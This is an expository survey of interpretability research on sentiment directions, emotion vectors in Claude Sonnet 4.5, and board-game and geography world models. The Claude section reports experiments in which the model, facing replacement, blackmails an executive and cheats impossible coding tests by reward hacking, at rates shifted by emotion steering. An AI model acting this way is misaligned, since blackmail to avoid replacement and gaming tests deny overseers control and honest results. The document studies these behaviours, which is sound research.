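Suppose the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0.8), as before, and the activation is (2, 1) for a positive review and (1, −2) for a negative one. Their projections onto the direction are 2 and −1. To give the negative review the positive review's projection, we add three times the direction to its activation and get (2.8, 0.4). The component at right angles to the direction stays the same. If the model now classifies the review as positive, changing the sentiment projection alone was enough to change the result.

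The harder test used phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the film-review dataset on which OpenAI had tested its 2017 network. The researchers put each phrase into a prompt ending in "Review Sentiment:" and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". They discarded the 17% of phrases that Pythia-1.4b misclassified and formed 460 pairs from the rest. All the directions still came from the toy adjectives. The table shows the percentage of cases in which patching at a single layer reversed the model's preference.

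| Method | Toy reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Mean difference | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| k-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| PCA | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

These results come from whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, every method did far better than the random direction. A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template can reverse the model's verdict on real film reviews. On Treebank phrases, the direction generally worked best near the middle of the network, which wouldn't be expected if it only reflected the words' fixed vectors.

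DAS may have flipped more predictions than the other methods because it found the direction the model uses, while they picked up irrelevant differences between the adjectives. But DAS is also the only method that searches for a large effect on the output, and Tigges and colleagues warn that such a search can overfit or push activations outside their normal range. The other methods' low flip rates also understate their effect, because a flip requires moving the gap between the two scores at least 50% of the way to a full reversal. Patching along the mean difference moved it 27.5% of the way on average.

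DAS can also look for a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of one direction. With three dimensions, the flip rate on Treebank phrases fell from 53.5% to 39.4%. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the template, so the part that carries over to other text seems to be one-dimensional, at least when measured with this method.

### Sentiment gathered at commas and names

At the end of a review, a transformer can use attention to retrieve sentiment directly from earlier words like "horrible". Tigges and colleagues found that it partly does this, but that it also gathers sentiment along the way at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, periods and names. They call this gathering the summarization motif.

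They first traced sentiment in GPT-2 small through individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. On the toy reviews, two heads in layer 7 move sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie". Heads in later layers read it from there, while others read it directly from the adjective and verb.

A second template describes one person who loves parties and another who hates them, and both receive an invitation. The text ends with one of their names and "feels very", and the model should continue with "excited" or "nervous" depending on who is named. In Pythia-2.8b, information about whether that person likes parties passed through the comma after "loves parties" or "hates parties", then through the repeated name and the word "feels".

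To measure how much sentiment information passed through punctuation, the researchers froze the attention weights, so that every token attended to the same positions as before, and swapped only the information it received from them. Swapping the content of the phrases before the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 38%, swapping only the commas and periods reduced it by 37%, and swapping everything reduced it by 75%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text, such as a remark about someone's hat, followed each preference, swapping the periods had 15% more effect than swapping the phrases. Without the irrelevant text, swapping the periods had less than a third of the effect of swapping the phrases.

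When the same experiment was run on larger models, swapping the punctuation had a far greater effect than swapping the phrases in Mistral-7B (100% against 16%), but about the same effect in Qwen-7B (36% against 32%). So models other than Pythia also rely on punctuation, but how much they rely on it varies a lot.

For real film reviews, the researchers again chose sentences that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, but this time they used only sentences with a comma. Ablating the DAS direction at every token in every layer, by replacing each projection with its average value, lowered accuracy to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Ablating random directions instead lowered accuracy by less than one point.

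Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18 of the 50 points, or 36%. Commas accounted for nearly half of the total effect, even though the researchers had not checked that the commas followed words with any sentiment. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, one more than removing the sentiment direction there, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction.

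The 2024 version adds a test on 2,000 longer IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Ablating the direction everywhere lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%. These are much stronger tests of whether a model uses what it represents than the experiments on the 2017 network, because they remove the sentiment direction while the model is running and then check the model's own answer.

### How negation changes the value

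In the first layers of GPT-2 small, a word's value along the sentiment direction mostly reflects the word alone, but in later layers it also reflects the surrounding words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you.", "fail" and "doubt" start with negative values and "like" with a positive one. A few layers later, all three have changed sign. On 27 examples of this kind, the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

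Single neurons that write to the sentiment direction show part of the mechanism. One neuron in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Other neurons respond to "but" after "not bad", or to phrases like "on the other hand" after something negative. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that the same mechanism can include both neurons with readable roles and a direction spread over many entries.

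### One direction, or the average of many?

Tigges and colleagues chose sentiment in advance and built their examples around it, so their method can't show whether the model represents sentiment as one property. They say their direction could be an average of several more specific ones used for different tasks. It is also unclear whether positive and negative are two ends of one scale or two separate properties. The researchers found another direction that marks words as emotionally loaded, whether good or bad. Adding the sentiment direction to it gives a "positive" direction and subtracting the sentiment direction gives a "negative" one, so either pair of directions describes the same plane.

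The original models are small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters (trained weights). In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three instruction-trained Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, linear probes on the last token distinguished positive from negative reviews with about 90% accuracy or better. Averaging over all tokens often worked better, which makes sense if sentiment is represented at many points in the text. When asked directly, the smallest model answered only 72% of Treebank questions correctly, while the best probe on it reached 94.5%. Either the model fails to use much of the sentiment information the probe can read, or it struggles with the instructions.

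Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether one direction is enough. GPT-4o wrote positive and negative accounts of 221 events, each in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the activation for the negative account from the activation for the positive one in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model. The average difference over many pairs pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for the events used to find that direction, with a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. At 20%, removing the shared part shortens the difference by only about 11%.

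Some of the remainder is probably the wording of the two texts, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. Du and colleagues removed the shared sentiment direction from the tone part and steered Llama along what was left. This made formal sentences casual and casual sentences formal, and the outputs kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. So a single direction describes what positive texts have in common, but it misses most of the difference between a particular positive text and its negative counterpart.

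It is less clear whether newer models use the direction as heavily as Pythia did. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built an axis from short stories about eight emotions and a neutral baseline. Removing this axis lowered the sentiment accuracy of a probe trained on the unaltered activations by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B and 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B. These drops show how much the probe depends on the axis, but the model's own answers were not tested. Adding the axis during generation steered Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect on Qwen or Gemma.

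In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen2.5 models. On film reviews, a mean-difference sentiment direction shifted the gap between "positive" and "negative" about five times as much as the strongest of 50 random directions. A direction built from emotion labels did worse than the strongest random one until the researchers removed a pattern common to neutral text. Such a pattern might also explain why Radwan's axis failed to steer Qwen, although the two studies used different models and measured different outputs.

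Khan and colleagues also extended Radwan's removal test to the space spanned by eight emotion directions, comparing it with random removals that changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random removals did. On film reviews the difference was only about 0.6 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These differences are much smaller than the 38-point drop in Pythia, but the experiments aren't equivalent, since the matched removals took out only part of the emotion space, which covered only 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction.

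## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The sentiment studies mostly distinguished positive from negative sentiment. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They found a direction in the residual stream for each. Steering along some of these directions changed which tasks the model said it preferred, how often it blackmailed someone in a test, and how often it cheated on programming problems.

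Unlike the 2017 network, GPT-2 and Pythia, which were trained only to predict text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also went through post-training. Anything found inside it could come from either pretraining or post-training.

### Building 171 emotion vectors

For each emotion word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, because the first few sentences may not yet reveal what the character feels.

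Write a_s for the averaged activation of story s, and S_e for the stories about emotion e. The emotion vector is the average for that emotion minus the average over all emotions:

$$m_e = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s \in S_e} a_s, \qquad v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

This is the mean-difference method from the sentiment work, except that the comparison group is all the emotions together. Anything all the stories share, such as being short English fiction, cancels out. The topics also cancel out, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics.

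The last step removes directions that vary a lot even in text without emotion. The researchers ran the model on neutral dialogues and found the principal components that explain half the variance in its activations. They then subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto those components, as in ablation.

The cleaning can delete real differences between emotions along with the noise. Suppose there are only three emotions and two dimensions, and the averages are (3, 1) for "calm", (1, 1) for "bored" and (2, 4) for "angry". Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), gives the vectors (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). If neutral text varies mainly along the first dimension, the cleaning removes that dimension and leaves (0, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 2). "Angry" still differs from the other two, but "calm" and "bored" are now identical.

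In practice the cleaning seems to do little harm. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained. Claude's original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of the same size with the same prompt. The cleaning removed 18% of the variance in Gemma's emotion vectors. A correlation with human ratings, one of the main results, was 0.62 without the cleaning and 0.67 with it.

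### Do the vectors track emotion?

Because the vectors were built from stories, they might have responded only to the habits of those stories. To check this, researchers first ran the model on a large collection of other documents. Each vector activated most strongly on passages clearly linked to its emotion, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the study. The vectors also responded when nobody named the emotion. When a user asked Claude to review an attached contract but there was no attachment, the "surprised" vector spiked as the model's reasoning reached the missing file. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model generated text about how much of its token budget it had used.

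These situations still differ in many words, so a stricter test changed only a number. In each prompt, a user reports having taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and asks for advice. The researchers measured the vectors immediately before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less so. Because the words are the same at every dose, a vector that only detected frightening words could not produce this pattern, and the model has to combine the number with what the drug does.

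Hollowell found a less clear link between such vectors and emotional content in Gemma. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked among the top passages for both. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the most activating token in 25 million was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so this is partly a general property of extreme values. But in the 148 top documents that contained the emotion word, activation peaked on that word only 9 times.

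Vectors for related emotions also shared many peaks. The top-20 lists for sixteen kinds of fear had 320 entries but only 72 distinct peaks, many of them on descriptions of a racing heart. The stories may explain this, since a writer who cannot say that a character is afraid will often describe the character's pulse. Hollowell concludes that the vectors are reliable for finding emotional passages but poor for identifying which token carries the emotion. Each of the 171 vectors was more active on its own stories than on ordinary text, by at least one standard deviation of its activity on ordinary text.

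The emotion vectors in Claude are mostly local, meaning they reflect the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, reports in its summary of the evidence that the model has separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those from the third-person stories.

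Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character would carry through a conversation, whether or not the character expressed it. They trained a logistic regression to detect this state, but its activations on natural documents were very weak and its top passages had little recognizable emotion, which they attributed to overfitting. The 2017 sentiment neuron also tracked local sentiment rather than a lasting state.

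### The shape of the emotion space

The first principal component of Claude's 171 emotion vectors accounted for about 27% of their variance, and the second accounted for about 14%.

The first component resembles what psychologists call valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second resembles arousal, or how intense it is. Of the 171 words, 45 also appear in a set of human ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Across those 45 words, position along the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. When the researchers sorted the emotions into ten clusters, they fell into recognizable families.

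The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in small models has a counterpart here, as the main axis of a larger space of emotion concepts. But almost three quarters of the variance in that space lies along other axes. A sentiment score would hardly distinguish terror from grief, for example, because both are unpleasant.

The evidence for the second axis, arousal, is weaker than for the first, valence. In Gemma, Hollowell obtained correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, close to Claude's. When he recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the median correlation for arousal dropped to 0.43, and in two-thirds of the sets another component matched arousal better. He therefore counts only valence as replicated.

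Some of this structure is present before the network does any computation. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from Gemma's token embeddings alone, and their main axis had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence. The figure for arousal was only 0.18. Pleasant and unpleasant stories use different words, and those words have different embeddings. The layers then add to this structure, much more for arousal than for valence.

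### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To test whether emotion vectors influence the model's behavior, the researchers first had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and compared each activity's score with how strongly it activated each emotion vector. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile", so either vector alone accounts for about half of the variation in preference.

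This could just mean that pleasant activities are both popular and described in pleasant words, so the researchers steered the model with an emotion vector while it read some of the options. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those options by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an option that won half the time against some alternative would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% after losing 303. The model stated its preferences between descriptions and did not have to carry out any of the activities.

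In the blackmail test, which comes closer to real conduct, Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The "desperate" vector first became active on other people's desperate emails, such as the executive's plea to a colleague to keep quiet. Its activation rose again as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail.

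Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the highest rate as 72% and the lowest as 0%. These rates are from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model Anthropic released rarely chooses blackmail in this test.

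Other vectors had effects that a simple scale from good to bad would not predict. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, although nervousness is an unpleasant emotion. Anthropic compares this to removing the model's hesitation. These varied results are evidence that the vectors carry specific information, since a disturbance that only made the model erratic would probably not raise the blackmail rate in one case and reduce it to zero in another.

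In the second behavioral test, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The test lists all shared a mathematical property, so a program could pass by using a shortcut that wouldn't work for lists in general. Developers call using such shortcuts reward hacking. The activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat this way more often, and steering toward "calm" made it do so less often.

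The model's tone did not always show the change in its state. When the researchers suppressed the "calm" vector, the model wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Increasing the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the vectors themselves, and warns that training a model not to express emotions might only teach it to hide them.

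### What pretraining supplies and what post-training changes

Anthropic's explanation is that models learn to represent emotions because this helps them predict the next token. An angry customer, for example, writes a different message from a satisfied one. Post-training then teaches the model to play an assistant, and the model uses the same representations for the assistant as for other characters. If this is right, the vectors should already exist in the base model, before post-training.

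Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by applying the same vectors to the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The activations of the 171 vectors in the two versions had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training shifted the activations in similar ways on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of shifts. It raised the activations of vectors such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered those of intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Post-training apparently gave the assistant a more subdued temperament in general, not just in difficult conversations.

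This comparison relies on the assumption that the vectors, which came from the post-trained model, mean the same thing in the base model. Building the vectors separately in each version avoids this assumption. Hollowell (2026) did this for Gemma 2 at three sizes in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*. Here are the results for the largest and smallest models, with Claude's for comparison.

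| Model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 27% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, post-trained | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, post-trained | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 |

At all three sizes, post-training made the first axis match valence slightly better and the second match arousal slightly worse, but every change was smaller than the threshold Hollowell had set in advance. He also compared the tables of similarities between all pairs of emotions. The base and post-trained tables agreed at above 0.99, where 1 means identical.

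This is good evidence that pretraining is enough to produce the map, at least in Gemma. It is weaker evidence that the models understand emotion in the same way, because they were all given the same stories. When Hollowell split the topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion across them, simple word counts gave the right match about 88% of the time, as often as the models' vectors did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, also wrote all the stories, so even the base models were given an assistant's portrayal of emotions.

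Post-training affects the *use* of the map differently in different models. In Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the activation of "guilty", "remorseful" and "nostalgic" on neutral dialogues and raised "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". These shifts were at most weakly related to Claude's. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared how base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models continued the same opening of a reply, cut off either after 20 tokens or at the first sign of emotion. In Gemma, post-training amplified expressions of distress. Models with similar maps can evidently become assistants with quite different temperaments, whether or not their developers intend it.

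### Representing, being influenced and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behavior modeled on human emotions and driven by representations of emotion concepts. Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, object to the word "functional". They ask whether the representations function as emotions do, by interpreting situations and reorganizing how the mind responds to them. They don't require a body, a face or conscious feeling.

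Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the idea that Claude interprets events as people do when they form emotions. People appraise an event by judging how relevant it is to their concerns and how much control they have over it, and their emotion depends on that appraisal. Claude's response to the Tylenol dose looks somewhat like this. But appraisal is flexible, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross add that brain imaging has failed to find a consistent neural signature for each emotion. A meta-analysis of hundreds of studies found no distinct brain regions for individual emotions such as fear and anger. They therefore think that one stable vector per emotion looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotional state.

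The contrast with the brain may be less sharp than this suggests. Each emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method would return one stable vector per emotion however much the individual stories differed, as individual texts did in Du and colleagues' work on sentiment. The vectors show that instances of fear have something in common inside Claude, but those instances could still differ from one another.

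Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on the second function mixed, though they mostly argue against it. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the threat has passed. Claude, by contrast, performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. They think its emotion vectors change the output as any other context does, without reorganizing the processing that produces it.

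A transformer always runs the same sequence of layers, but it recomputes its attention weights from the residual stream, so adding a "desperate" vector could well change which earlier tokens the model draws on. Researchers could measure whether it narrows attention to the threat, as fear does in people. Goldenberg and Gross ask for this kind of evidence, specifically sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the type of response. They note that a frightened crowd can show such changes although no single body contains its fear, so they see no reason in principle why a language model could not. The requirement that the changes be sustained may be harder to meet, because Claude's vectors are local and a search for a lasting state found none.

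Much of the dispute disappears when three claims are separated. The first is that Claude represents emotion concepts, which Goldenberg and Gross accept. The second is that these representations influence what Claude does, which the steering experiments support and Goldenberg and Gross do not deny. The disagreement is over whether that influence should be called emotion. The third claim is that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic says explicitly that none of the experiments bears on it. A concept of an emotion can influence behavior without the emotion being felt, as when a novelist in a good mood writes a despairing character.

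---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The researcher reported that the arXiv copy of the Sofroniew paper was marked "not to be used", with a notice not to look for it elsewhere, and asked whether they could read the transformer-circuits.pub copy (S6). I saw no answer, so I did not use S6. The section relies on the other pages, and the preference figures (0.71, −0.74, +212, −303) come from your brief. Without S6, the section lacks the measured effects on sycophancy and the reward-hacking rates with their baselines. I can add them if you clear S6.

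## Game boards, places and dates recovered from text

An Othello board after 30 moves has one correct state, and Paris has one latitude, so researchers can count a probe's mistakes square by square or measure them in kilometers. Emotion vectors have no such answer to check against, because nobody can say exactly how desperate a passage is. For boards and places, researchers can also check whether the model's behavior fits the hidden state in unfamiliar situations, which is a much harder test.

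### A transformer trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs change color. Four discs fill the center at the start, so a game can be written as a list of up to 60 squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They gave it 60 tokens, one for each playable square, but no description of the grid, the colors or the rules. They trained one copy on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human players.

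The top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorization can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained a copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

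Legal play depends on where the discs are, so the researchers trained a probe for each square to say whether it was empty, black or white. Even at the best layer, linear probes got about 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only about 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got 25.4% wrong on the untrained network, so training must have made the board easier to read.

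### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form. The network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, and the current player changes with every move. Li and colleagues had concluded that the form was nonlinear because their probes used the wrong labels.

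Suppose that, for some square, projecting the network's activations onto one direction gives +1 for "mine" (a disc of the player to move) and −1 for "yours" (an opponent's disc). A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the opposite. Over a whole game both colors take both values, so no threshold can separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can recover the color by combining the projection with information about whose turn it is. A linear probe can't, but it succeeds when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The error rates below are for the synthetic-game network, at the best layer in each case.

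| Study | Probe | Labels | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | one hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 63.0% |

The 63% is oddly high. A fairer comparison is to guess each square's most common state at that point in the game, which gives 38.2% errors.

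When Nanda and colleagues reran the linear probe with color labels, its accuracy stayed at about 75% in almost every layer. Identifying the empty squares and guessing the color of the rest would give roughly the same accuracy, since about half the squares are empty over an average game.

The network can find the empty squares easily, because each token names a square and a filled square stays filled. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares into the current position's residual stream. A probe could separate empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves, which is consistent with the network computing which pieces are "mine" and "yours".

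### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues took a partial game, picked one disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the other color. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They also tested boards that no legal game can reach, where the network couldn't have learned what to play from any game in its training data. The average there was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

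Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a direction to the residual stream at every layer. Pushing the model's representation of a disc toward "mine" or "yours" left 0.10 errors per position, and pushing it toward "empty" left 0.02. These edits give more precise evidence that the model uses its representation than steering sentiment can, because each one implies an exact list of legal moves rather than a change of tone.

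The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. Late in a game there are few empty squares and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared to 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses more than one method to find legal moves.

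### Chess and the strength of the players

The network trained on human Othello games represented the board less accurately, and even probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 9.4%. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that it had been trained on too few games. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, written in ordinary notation, to predict one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

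Linear probes on this model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities for each, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained model. Karvonen then simulated removing a piece the model was about to move by subtracting that piece's direction from the model's activations. This raised the share of moves that were legal on the changed board from 40.5% to 92%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves used the missing piece. Side effects probably account for some of the remaining errors, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the activations.

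In human games, unlike random ones, the next move also depends on the players' skill. A probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 Elo from games by players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model. Karvonen steered the model with a skill vector, the mean difference in activations between strong and weak players' games. Subtracting it cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. On boards that began with 20 random moves, however, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that a random opening looks like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. If so, the model could play better on these boards than it did without the vector.

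### Places and dates in Llama 2

A board follows from the moves in the prompt, but the location of a city must come from what the model learned in training. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such knowledge in Llama 2, a family of models from Meta trained on ordinary text. They ran each name through the pretrained model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear map from these activations A to the true coordinates or dates Y:

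$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The second term is an L2 penalty. The researchers used R² to measure accuracy on names they had left out of the fit. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Names | Number | Target | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
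| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones, so the model seems to represent the information linearly. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves it whether or not the text requires it. For headlines, the probes worked better on a period added at the end than on the last word. This fits the finding of Tigges and colleagues that models collect information about sentiment at punctuation marks.

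Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, and represents nothing else about location. The probe can give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude and will then place every city at the center of its country. Its R² would be high, but the countries' positions would have come from the probe's training labels, not from the model.

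To test this, they fitted probes with one whole country left out and then predicted the places in it. For each place, the error was the share of other places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the center of the map but at the wrong distance. Some of the geography therefore comes from the model, though Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence because the model might also have directions for groups of countries.

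Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track location or date. Holding one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. They also set neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia, an experiment that nobody did on the sentiment neuron. For one location neuron, the loss rose most on words like "Europe", as in "one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe". For another, it rose most on climate codes and temperatures. They list only the ten worst-affected passages per neuron, so these results show that the neurons matter for some passages but not how much they matter overall.

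### How much of the map is in the words

Towns that are close together tend to appear in the same texts. Imagine three towns along a road. Texts mention A with B eight times, B with C eight times, and A with C only twice. We can infer from these counts that B lies in the middle, even though no text gives a location. With thousands of towns, the same kind of reasoning can give an approximate map.

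Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that symmetries in how often pairs of words occur near each other determine the geometry of the learned representations. The theory also predicts how the error of a linear coordinate probe depends on the number of dimensions it uses. They found the predicted structure in simple word vectors and in transformers. It survived large changes to the pair frequencies, which they attribute to many words contributing to it at once.

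In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result such statistics can reproduce. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. A word's static vector is the same in every text and is learned from the words that appear near it. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Some of the clues were indirect. For example, names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places had vectors closer to those of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

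Llama 2 did much better on the same names, with 0.87 and 0.78 for its smallest version. But part of the gap exists because averaged word vectors can't distinguish people or places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about one known place or person. On the names that have such vectors, the article vectors scored 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, while Llama 2 scored about 0.90 and 0.82. This comparison favors the article vectors, because a language model must identify the person or place from the name alone. Still, it shows that a probe can reach most of Llama 2's score without any network processing the name.

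However, R² does not show how much closer Llama 2's predictions were. Half of them were within 758 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Most of the variation in location is between countries, so putting each place at the center of its country gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Llama 2 therefore has some detail that the word vectors lack, but not much. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent instead of a country, all the representations did worse than guessing the continent's average location.

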